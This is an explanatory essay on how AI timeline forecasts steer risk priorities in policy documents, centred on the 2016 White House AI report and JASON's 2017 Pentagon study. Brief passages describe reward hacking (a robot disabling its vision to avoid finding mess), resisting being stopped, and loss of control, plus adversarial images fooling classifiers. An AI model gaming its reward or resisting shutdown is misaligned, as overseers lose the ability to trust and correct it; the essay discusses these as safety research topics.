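# How Timeline Assumptions in Policy Analyses Decide Which AI Risks Get Attention

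## What a timeline assumption is and how it works inside a policy document

A timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline assumption is a belief about how soon an AI capability will arrive that a policy document relies on, whether or not its authors state it. Governments, regulators, defence ministries and think tanks all make such assumptions, because nobody can write a ten-year strategy without some idea of what the technology will do in that time. These assumptions affect which dangers they treat as urgent. Officials who expect AI to keep sorting images and ranking search results will worry about faulty or biased sorting. If they expect systems that can run a laboratory within the decade, they will worry about other dangers as well, and may have to start spending now.

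Two lengths of time matter alongside the forecast. The planning horizon is the number of years ahead that a document is meant to cover. The lead time is the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having it in working order. A near-term risk is a harm that the document treats as already present or likely within the planning horizon. A speculative risk is one that it treats as too distant or too unproven to act on now. These are different reasons for setting a harm aside, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

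### Kinds of AI, and how definitions move the dates

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing chess. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act, whose definition, as quoted by the European Commission, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across most or all cognitive tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses the threshold "all or almost all" such tasks. A model can be general-purpose without being AGI because it may do many tasks but do some of them worse than people.

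In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They list seven other definitions, including AI that can automate AI research and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

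Assuming a different timeline can lead to different advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had warned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company announced that it had built AGI. The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The runs were discussions, not controlled experiments, and participants also differed over whether to fear China or unsafe AI more.

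### Five ways an assumption steers attention

Authors' beliefs about timing affect a document's definitions, sorting of harms, budget, standard of proof and list of things to monitor.

How a policy document defines AI determines which systems its rules cover. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019 with the views of AI researchers. Of the definitions in the documents, 57% likened machines to human thought or behaviour, while about two-thirds of the researchers in one survey preferred definitions based on technical function. Four in five researchers counted automated licence-plate readers as AI, but city employees in an earlier study did not, so officials applying a law on "AI" might leave the cameras out. Krafft and colleagues infer that human-like definitions suit hypothetical future machines and may draw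 regulators away from systems already in use. They did not measure how much space each document gave to each harm, so this remains a plausible inference. It is also dated, because human-like definitions now fit chatbots that millions of people already use. Regulating AI by listing its uses can err in the other direction, because it assumes that each system has a particular use, which a general-purpose model does not.

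The date a policy document assumes most directly affects whether it treats a harm as present or speculative. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts thought the worst risks of general-purpose AI were decades away, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Others expected that severe dangers to public safety could come within a few years. Given the same evidence, an official with a ten-year horizon will class loss of control as speculative if they accept the first estimate, but will have to plan for it if they accept the second.

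Money and staff tend to go to the risks that a timeline assumption makes look urgent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that timelines could affect funding decisions and argues that they should affect research, because safety experiments on current machine-learning methods are worth more if powerful AI is coming soon and is therefore likelier to use those methods. Sarma and colleagues separate timeline-contingent strategies, which make sense only if AI arrives at a certain time, from investments that pay off whenever it arrives. Aggressive safety requirements in the next few years presuppose short timelines, while waiting to see how jobs change before adjusting the workforce presupposes long ones. Technical expertise inside government is useful either way. An optimistic forecast may also speed up AI development by attracting funding and talent.

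How much proof authors demand before acting depends on how much harm they think waiting will do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act early and risk adopting useless or even harmful measures, or wait for conclusive evidence and leave society exposed. Researchers have solid data on harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An agency that asks for field data on every harm will therefore favour present harms, even if it does not intend to. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) attribute part of the division among AI policy scholars to the different levels of probability they require before far-reaching action. Waiting until things are clearer is reasonable only if there is time to wait. Stix and Maas set out the case for it, which is that future systems may differ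 too much from today's for present work to help, but they doubt that many people hold this view deeply.

Some rule-makers try to settle in advance what will count as proof by naming a trigger. A compute threshold is a legal or policy limit set at an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A capability threshold is a stated level of measured or expected ability at which extra safeguards must be in place. Computation is easier to observe than capability, but Sarma and colleagues consider it a crude guide because it does not by itself determine what a model can do.

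What officials monitor affects how soon they find out that a timeline assumption is wrong. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that made it, from its spread into widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A labour ministry can reasonably watch wages and employment, but a security agency needs earlier signs, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before anyone sells it. Officials who assume that such a model is decades away have little reason to pay for frequent tests of the most advanced systems, so they don't collect the evidence that would correct them. This lengthens the revision lag, which is the time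 between the appearance of evidence against a timeline assumption and the assumption's removal from official documents.

### The "near-term" and "long-term" labels

Writers on AI policy often reduce these judgements to two labels. "Near-term" issues usually include privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, while "long-term" issues usually concern AGI or machines more capable than any person. The labels also refer to two camps of researchers. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes some hostility between them, with people in the near-term camp calling the other side's worries a distraction and some in the long-term camp replying that their own problems matter far more than any others.

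Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" merge four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain the harm is, and how extreme it is. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can rate high on one and low on another. For example, algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations. A document with separate chapters on near-term and long-term issues has no natural place for that harm. Specialists also mix these questions. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

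The confusion can lead critics to rebut a claim the other side didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the real disagreement is about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem today. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had already objected on grounds of feasibility in 2015. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody had set foot there.

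Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the four questions are not independent, since anyone who looks for very large harms may have to accept more speculation. They also think that much of the dispute over advanced AI still depends on whether large advances are possible soon. They were writing about researchers' priorities, but the analysis applies equally well to government texts. When officials set a harm aside as "long-term", they may mean that the technology is far off, that the harm is unproven, or that it will build up slowly. Only the claim about the technology is a timeline assumption. Postponing one set of issues may also make another worse because, as Stix and Maas point out, problems people call near-term can leave a society more vulnerable to the dangers of advanced AI later.

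### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures to show how much a timeline assumption alone can change a decision. Suppose a government plans ten years ahead and is considering a safeguard against one dangerous capability. One analyst thinks the capability has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance that the capability arrives within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years, 3% a year gives 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and 0.1% a year gives about 1%.

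Suppose the safeguard costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if the capability arrived. Assume for now that it works perfectly and is ready at once. If *P* is the chance that the capability arrives at some point in the whole period, preparing pays when *P* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the loss must be more than 1/*P* times the cost. That factor is about 4 for the analyst who says 3% and about 100 for the one who says 0.1%. For a safeguard that costs $10 million, the loss must exceed roughly $38 million for the first analyst and $1 billion for the second. If both put the loss at $200 million, the first recommends the safeguard and the second leaves it out, and neither has to mention a date.

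A lead time of five years changes the calculation, because the safeguard does nothing if the capability arrives in the first five years. At 3% a year, the chance of that is about 14%. The safeguard helps only if the capability arrives in years six to ten, and the chance of that is about 12%.

| Yearly chance | Chance over ten years | Loss-to-cost ratio at which preparing pays, safeguard ready at once | Chance in years six to ten | Loss-to-cost ratio at which preparing pays, five-year lead time |
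|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | about 4 | 12% | about 8 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 100 | 0.5% | about 200 |

The lead time roughly doubles the loss needed to justify the safeguard, so analysts who count only the next ten years may reject it as too slow. But the same lead time makes delay more harmful. If the government waits five years for clearer evidence before starting, the safeguard will be ready just as the planning horizon ends, too late to avert any losses within it. Officials can wait for a warning sign before starting a measure that takes a month, but for one that takes five years they need the warning five years ahead. Only something quicker to build could reduce the 14%, so Sarma and colleagues advise governments to begin at once and to prioritize actions they can carry out quickly.

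In real cases, the yearly chance may rise as the technology improves, which puts more of the danger in the years when the safeguard is ready. The loss may also be spread over time. McAleese, following Bostrom, separates step risks, which spike around a single event, from state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A late safeguard can't help with a step risk that has already struck, but it can still avert part of a state risk. The least reliable number is usually *L*. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a large enough catastrophe, while the harms of premature regulation, such as research that nobody pursued, are hard to count.

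### Finding an assumption that nobody stated

Policy authors seldom write down a yearly chance, so readers have to infer what they believed. Military planners have a method for this. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar tells planners to list what a finished plan assumes and pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success depends on them, and vulnerable, meaning events could overturn them. People can make such assumptions without noticing. In late 2000, Dewar's team suggested to the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the boom would continue. He was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before he had finished.

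The easiest timeline assumptions to find in a document about AI are in its dates. The planning horizon and the date of the next review show how long the authors expect their picture of the technology to hold, and a ten-year strategy without any review implies that they expect no important surprise for ten years. Appeals to expert consensus also contain timeline assumptions. A sentence such as "most experts believe AGI is decades away" gives a forecast without stating its probability, defining AGI or naming the experts. A single phrase can contain an assumption too. The 2016 White House report on AI referred to "long-term concerns" about AGI and so, as Prunkl and Whittlestone observe, implicitly equated long-term concerns with concerns about AGI.

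Missing definitions are easy to overlook. Krafft and colleagues found that 15 of their 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Authors who define narrow applications at length but never define a general-purpose system probably did not expect to need the term. A harm's place in a document often reveals more about the assumed timeline than its label does. In practice, a document treats a harm as near-term if it assigns a budget and a responsible agency to address it, and as speculative if it mentions the harm only in a closing paragraph on future research.

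None of these clues is strong alone. For example, Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of their 2026 edition partly to complement other bodies' work, including that of a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't show when they expect those harms. A stronger test, which follows from Dewar's method, is to suppose the capability arrives in three years instead of thirty and see which recommendations still make sense. Those that no longer do depended on the timeline. This test doesn't examine the belief that progress in AI is inevitable, which *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a critical study of AI policy in several countries, identifies as common.

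Later events are a poor standard for judging an assumption, as two of Dewar's examples show. In 1940 a group of American officers met to identify events that could lead to conflict, and they dismissed without examination a suggestion that Japan might attack a navy base in Hawaii from the air. Dismissing it that way would have been a mistake even if the attack had never come. In 1987 analysts noticed that a proposed American military doctrine took for granted a continuing lead in long-range weapons. That assumption held, but it was still worth exposing, and the doctrine was revised to address it openly.

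Policy writers should be judged by what they could have known when they wrote. According to Sarma and colleagues, median forecasts of 2050 or later were common around 2020, so an official who repeated such a date was following the usual estimates. It is fairer to ask whether the official gave a range and named any evidence that would call for a new one. There was already reason for caution, because a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, cited by Sarma and colleagues, had found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Anyone writing policy from 2016 onwards could have known that a confident date from experts deserved little weight, whether it was early or late.

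## The 2016 White House report on the future of AI

On 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI developed the report after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The report surveyed what AI could do, what it might be good for and what could go wrong, and made 23 recommendations. It also gave an expected timeline for AGI, which it called General AI, and advice on how much weight policymakers should give to worries about it.

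### The forecast and its footnote

John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, said in a signed cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. In the main text, the council wrote more flatly that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades" and that this was the consensus of private-sector experts. In the footnote to that sentence, however, it reported that expert opinion ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

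The report later cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the council's forecast that such AI was "very unlikely" by 2036. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance over the 24 years to 2040 implies a chance of about 44% over the 20 years to 2036. If the yearly chance instead rises steadily from zero, the 20-year figure is still about 38%. The council reasonably called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", but it did not explain why its own forecast deserved more trust.

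The experts' range could start in 2030 even if the chance of AGI before 2036 was small, since perhaps only a few of them gave early dates. But the main text omitted both the range and the probability, so anyone who skipped the footnote would have thought the experts agreed, when their estimates differed by centuries. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), published the same day as the report, said that such systems "are decades away" and quoted the council's conclusion that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It did not mention 2030 or the survey.

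The council had grounds for caution. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Researchers at the workshops saw no clear path to General AI, and many commenters were sceptical too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on long-term AI risk, published excerpts from the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In one, a representative of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of "superintelligent AI".

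Yet the council also had evidence that experts could err in the other direction. On a popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and the council noted that this progress had surprised AI experts. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding counts against a confident 20-year forecast as much as against a hopeful one. The council did give a range and name developments that should prompt a new estimate, which is more than most policy authors do. But a range that began in 2030 was weak support for its advice that long-term concerns should hardly affect policy.

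### The same policies either way

The council also supported that advice by arguing that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superhuman AI were justified. It held that the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. If this is right, an official who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2130 can back the same programme, and a wrong forecast does little harm. RAND's researchers gave related advice in 2026 when they favoured measures that work across timelines, but the council went further by implying that the government needed almost no others in the near to medium term.

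Technical research supports the argument best. The council quoted a list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who illustrated each with a cleaning robot. In reward hacking, a robot rewarded for a room without messes switches off its vision so that it won't find any. Scalable oversight means getting a robot to behave well when people can check only some of what it does, such as its decisions about which stray objects are rubbish. These problems matter to a company that wants to sell robots soon, and they would matter more in a system that can outwit its owners. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which worried about such systems, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics to the White House, including both of these problems.

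The institute's other two topics, interruptibility and value learning, fit less well. Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. Value learning means working out what people want without direct feedback, even when they aren't perfectly rational. A firm that makes cleaning robots has less reason to pay for research on either, so public money matters more. The government's companion research plan called the design of AI with human ethics and values "an open research area", a phrase later quoted by GCRI (2022), a research institute on catastrophic risks. But none of the report's 23 recommendations set aside money for this research. The council asked for more basic and long-term AI research in general, and left building a field of AI safety engineering to professionals and their societies.

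Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. They were arguing for steady funding, but the estimate also applies to safety methods. Work that began in 2016 would mature in 2031 at the earliest, a year after the first date in the council's range. A government that gave 2030 even a modest chance would have wanted to start a dedicated safety programme immediately. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI made a milder version of this point in his comment. He called alignment with users' values a very long-term need, but said public funding could help researchers address it before serious problems occurred.

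The two groups of officials would probably also have disagreed about how fast AI should advance. The council wanted more federal funding for AI partly to speed up progress. It quoted Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides Michael Garris prepared as co-chair of the subcommittee, lists "general, scalable, human-like AI" among the research plan's long-term investments. Officials who think the fears unfounded would see this as ordinary science funding, while those who think them justified would see it as bringing the danger closer and would at least want to fund methods of control first.

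Oversight of companies and agreements between states also take years to set up. The council relied on industry to keep the government informed voluntarily, although it foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive. A legal duty to report, or a government staff able to test advanced systems, would have required legislation, money and recruitment. Diplomacy can be even slower. States had been discussing autonomous weapons informally since 2014, and the council acknowledged that they still had no common understanding of what those weapons were. Anyone who thought the world might need an agreement on general AI in the 2030s had reason to start work on it well before then.

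There were good objections to such measures in 2016. Early rules might have fitted the eventual technology badly, and most commenters thought broad regulation of AI inadvisable. But these objections concern cost and feasibility, and they carry less weight if AGI may be 14 years away than if it is a century away. The council instead claimed that the right policies were nearly identical either way, but it didn't list the policies it compared. The claim mostly holds for research on current systems and for technical hiring, but the choice of whether to begin safeguards that take a decade or more to build depended on the forecast.

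### Which harms got recommendations

The harms to which the council gave the most space were those that AI systems of 2016 could already cause or soon would.

| Harm | Space in the main text | What the council recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with self-driving vehicles and drones | Five-page case study | Share safety data, automate air traffic management, keep developing the rules |
| Lost jobs and wider inequality | One page | Publish a separate report by the end of the year |
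| Unfair or unexplained decisions about people | About two pages | Verify that systems work and are fair, and review the terms of federal grants |
| Accidents when AI meets unforeseen situations | About two pages | Build a mature field of AI safety engineering |
| Cyberattacks | One page | Plan for AI and cybersecurity together |
| Misuse or failure of autonomous weapons | Two pages | Complete a single government-wide policy |
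| Superhuman AI beyond human control | One paragraph on the danger and one on the response | Nothing specific, apart from monitoring progress |

The council could set a precise standard for automated cars, which had to do at least as well as the American average of about one death per 100 million vehicle miles. The Department of Transportation was already writing rules for them. On fairness, the council cited an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica had found evidence of racial bias in a risk score that some judges used. It also described a photo-captioning system that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". In the paragraph on superhuman AI, the council described machines that people could no longer understand or control, with humanity "extinct at worst", and then noted that science fiction had long dealt with this scenario.

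The forecast explains only part of this pattern. Most of the harms near the top of the table had documented victims or test results and an agency with authority to act, while loss of control had neither. An official who required field evidence would have produced much the same list with no view about timelines. The council relied less on evidence of past harm in its pages on weapons, though. It recommended finishing a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons even though it wrote that their future was difficult to predict and that many new capabilities might soon be possible.

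Uncertainty played a similar part in the White House's separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which followed in December. The report predicted that AI would raise productivity, change the skills employers want, affect places and groups unevenly, churn the job market, and cost some workers their jobs in the short run and possibly for longer. It treated the size and speed of these effects as uncertain. AI might have no large new effects on the economy, or it might cause a shock that left many more workers in need of retraining. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the White House study drew on automation research by two of the school's own researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne.

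The White House concluded that because specific predictions were impossible, policymakers "must be prepared for a range of potential outcomes". It proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and supporting workers through the transition. It also called for "aggressive policy action" to help those who would lose out. Two months earlier, the same administration had reported that predictions for the arrival of General AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and had concluded that concerns about it should have little impact on policy.

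The difference can be defended, since earlier waves of automation had left data on wages and employment, and retraining also helps workers who lose their jobs for other reasons. No comparable record existed for AGI, and a useful response was harder to name. Even so, the December report showed how to plan without a firm date, by describing a mild and a severe outcome and assessing which policies would serve across the range. In October the council had asserted, without a similar analysis, that the answer for General AI would be the same either way.

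### How MIRI received the report

MIRI called the report "very promising", even though the council had told policymakers to give MIRI's main concern little weight. It singled out the council's advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. It reproduced the passage on General AI without criticism, including the statement that long-term concerns about it should have little impact on current policy. It also noted that the council had cited a MIRI paper on past AI predictions and discussed the open problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

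The other comments help to explain this welcome. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted "fanciful doomsday scenarios" kept out of serious policy discussion. The council took neither line and said that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence. Official recognition, even as a low priority, was a gain for a small organisation whose subject many experts dismissed.

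MIRI's approval is weak evidence for the same-policies argument, however. The institute was reacting to a promise of research that had no budget yet, and advocates for a neglected cause have reason to welcome any recognition. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch had asked the White House for more than general encouragement. He wanted scientists trained to look for ways a system might fail, as security experts do, and he wanted work to begin immediately on a theory for reasoning about superintelligent machines before anyone switched one on, even for testing.

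### The plan to watch for milestones, and what became of it

Setting a distant danger aside is safer if somebody keeps watch for signs of its approach, and the council planned for this under the heading "Monitoring Progress in AI". Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could recognise that General AI might be near, and the answers fell into three groups:

- A single system takes on broader and less structured tasks. The example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
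- One method replaces several. Researchers then used separate techniques for different kinds of problem, and a method that covered many of them would be a warning.
- Somebody solves a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

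The list has held up well. Chatbots built on a single language model now translate between many languages and write verse in them, so anyone monitoring the milestones would have had progress to report by the early 2020s. But the council attached no dates or measurable thresholds to the milestones and didn't say what the government should do when one was reached.

The council gave its own subcommittee the main task of monitoring AI, reporting regularly to senior officials, updating the milestones as expert opinion changed, and considering reporting to the public. It also asked the government to follow progress in other countries, and industry to tell the government when milestones were likely to be reached soon. Obama described the reasoning in an interview that MIRI quoted. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence, and thought that if it took three or five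 decades, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". That holds only if the warning comes early enough for them to build whatever they need.

The arrangement soon lapsed. Garris's slides give the subcommittee's term as 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, so its charter was due to expire less than ten months after the council gave it an open-ended monitoring task. The subcommittee returned in 2018, under the Trump administration, with a different role. That June, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, described it as "recently reconstituted" and as the implementation arm of a new Select Committee on AI. The Select Committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists five functions, which concern research planning, priorities, agency programmes, access to data, and coordination with other committees. None mentions milestones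 or progress towards general AI.

The new committee's early work matched its charter. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018), the committee's members discussed how to promote research, make better use of federal data and computers, and train workers. They also considered how to track agencies' progress in carrying out the 2016 research plan, which is different from tracking the technology. A later council charter extended the subcommittee until the end of 2021. Officials may have discussed milestones in private, since the council had left public reporting optional, but the later charters did not assign anyone to do so.

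Congress restored part of the duty in a law enacted on 1 January 2021. Under the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a committee of outside experts must advise the president on 13 subjects, one of which includes "progress toward artificial general intelligence", and must report at least every three years. In October 2023 that committee, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, said in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), much as the council had in 2016, that arguments about existential risk should not distract from the risks that already exist. In September 2025, policymakers and experts at a forum in the US Capitol again discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

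## American defence advice from 2017 to 2021

The White House's plan to watch for General AI lapsed within a year, but by then the defence and intelligence agencies were collecting their own advice. In January 2017 the Pentagon received *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* from JASON, a historically secretive group of scientists who advise the American government. That July, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* through Harvard's Belfer Center. They had written it for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence services. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission set out its conclusions in a *Draft Final Report* dated January 2021 and published the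 final version that March.

All three groups thought AI would matter greatly in war, but they disagreed about whether defence planners should think about AI far more general than the systems of the time.

| Authors | Harms that led to recommendations | What they wrote about general AI |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, January 2017 | Systems that fail unpredictably, that nobody can verify and that enemies can fool | It is not advancing quickly, so research on it should be "modest" |
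| Allen and Chan, July 2017 | Loss of the American lead, accidents, attacks on AI systems, forged media | It is a speculative but plausible threat to humanity's existence |
| NSCAI, January 2021 draft | Chinese leadership in AI, slow adoption, cyberattack, disinformation | Breakthroughs are "decades away"; one paragraph, with no danger named |

### How JASON separated AI from AGI

The Pentagon office that sponsored the JASON study wanted AGI. Its officials complained that robots worked well in structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military, and they concluded that the country needed a science of general machine intelligence. They asked JASON whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs in acquiring knowledge, could yet build elements of general reasoning, and understood human social thinking well enough to design machines that users would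 trust. They also mentioned an open letter in which leading researchers had raised possible pitfalls of AI, and asked whether anyone could verify that such machines would do what people wanted.

JASON mostly answered no. The scientists called recent progress enormous but "domain specific" and attributed it to deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered networks of simple computing units on very large sets of examples. Most AI researchers were working on particular tasks, and AGI was a small specialism with a public profile "disproportionate to its size or present level of success".

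JASON drew much of its evidence from games. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory over a human champion at Go would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo won such a match in 2016, but it did so by combining trained networks with a very fast search through possible moves. JASON concluded that a machine without general intelligence can master a task that seems to require it.

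The scientists reasoned in the same way about weapons. The X-47B, an unmanned strike aircraft, could land on a carrier. The Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship, could track quiet submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot could demand a password and shoot anyone who answered wrongly. JASON called such machines "not even a small step" towards AGI, because they followed rules, however complicated, and could not set their own goals. The scientists added that the Pentagon might be confusing the public by calling these weapons autonomous.

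JASON then turned to public warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because they concerned AGI, which was not among the fast-moving areas of research. This is the weakest part of the study. JASON cited no survey of computer scientists and gave no date for AGI. It relied on a Stanford-based panel of AI researchers who saw no imminent threat, but that panel looked only as far as 2030, the earliest year in the 2016 White House report's range of expert forecasts.

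JASON also used two definitions of AGI interchangeably. In some passages AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and in others it is a machine that sets its own goals. A system can get better at many tasks without setting any goals, so a lack of progress on the second definition doesn't rule out progress on the first. Some dangers also don't depend on machines having goals of their own. Reward hacking, as in the case of the cleaning robot that switches off its vision, requires only a badly specified goal. The relevant method is reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error to raise a score. JASON presented it as an area of rapid progress but didn't discuss what happens when the score is the wrong one.

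The scientists saw that the boundary could move. They discussed a street scene with an accordion player and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. No machine of the time could discuss that question, but they thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with enough data about human activity. Elsewhere they explained how to train a network on language by feeding it a sentence one word at a time and training it to predict the next word. Developers later built general-purpose models by training much larger networks on that task. JASON mentioned translation and answering questions as uses for this training, but did not connect it with AGI.

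JASON underestimated, among other things, how large training runs would become. It estimated that training a network took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations, and engineers typically designed networks that 8 to 16 graphics chips could train within two weeks. The scientists knew that larger networks and training sets gave better results, but also that doubling both would quadruple the training time. They expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to improve energy efficiency by only about 20%. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, about 300 times the top of JASON's range. At 20% a generation, better manufacturing alone would take about 31 generations to provide a 300-fold increase for the same energy. JASON also expected better chip designs and more efficient networks to help, but companies achieved most of the increase by running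 far more chips at once. The panel came close to foreseeing this when it observed that only large organisations could now afford much of the most advanced research.

### JASON's warning about unpredictable failures

JASON was most concerned that deep learning would fail in ways nobody could foresee. The scientists grouped the missing qualities under the engineers' nickname "ilities": reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and so on, together with "attackability", or how easily an enemy can make the system go wrong. They thought these weaknesses might be hard to remove because of how neural networks work. Training sets millions or even billions of numbers inside a network, and the result depends on which examples the engineers use and in what order. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual cases. Nobody can work out from the numbers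 how a network will respond to every possible input.

In one example, a network correctly identified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which changes would push the image most directly towards the category "gibbon", and added them too faintly for a person to notice. The network identified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so there are far more possible images than anyone can test. JASON concluded that some pockets of them will always be misclassified. Such mistakes might be tolerable on a photo website, but probably not in a weapon.

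The scientists compared AI with software engineering, which had grown from a craft into a commercial practice and then, in some areas, into a profession with a scientific basis. They placed deep learning early in the commercial stage. They noted that a product that meets 80% of a need may sell well, but many military uses require the remaining 20%. They wanted testers to go beyond the written requirements and look for failures outside the conditions that designers expected.

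One of JASON's six recommendations was that the Pentagon help create a discipline of AI engineering, with particular attention to the "ilities", such as reliability and maintainability. Four others covered research in fast-moving areas, the labelling of military data, shared computing resources, and AI for small devices. In the remaining one, JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and to give significant support to AI that helps people do their jobs. JASON rebutted the idea of existential danger in a few paragraphs and made no recommendation about it.

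JASON's warnings about failure held up well. Four years later NSCAI still described machine-learning systems as opaque, prone to absorbing bias from their data, and poor at handling conditions unlike those of their training. It devoted a chapter of its draft to establishing justified confidence in AI, and it cited the same 2014 paper as JASON on the hidden costs of maintaining such systems. JASON needed no forecast of AGI to identify these faults, because they already existed, and they remained in the larger networks that followed. In this respect JASON's advice supports the White House council's claim that work on present systems prepares for later ones, though testing whether a system misidentifies pandas won't reveal whether a more capable one is pursuing the wrong goal.

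The panel was less consistent about self-driving cars. It wrote in the summary that policy now limited self-driving vehicles more than technology did, but in a later chapter that their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments" and that comparable military vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work. The later chapter was more accurate, so JASON was too optimistic in its summary about this specialised use of AI. In the study as a whole, it gave too little weight to the chance of rapid progress towards general systems.

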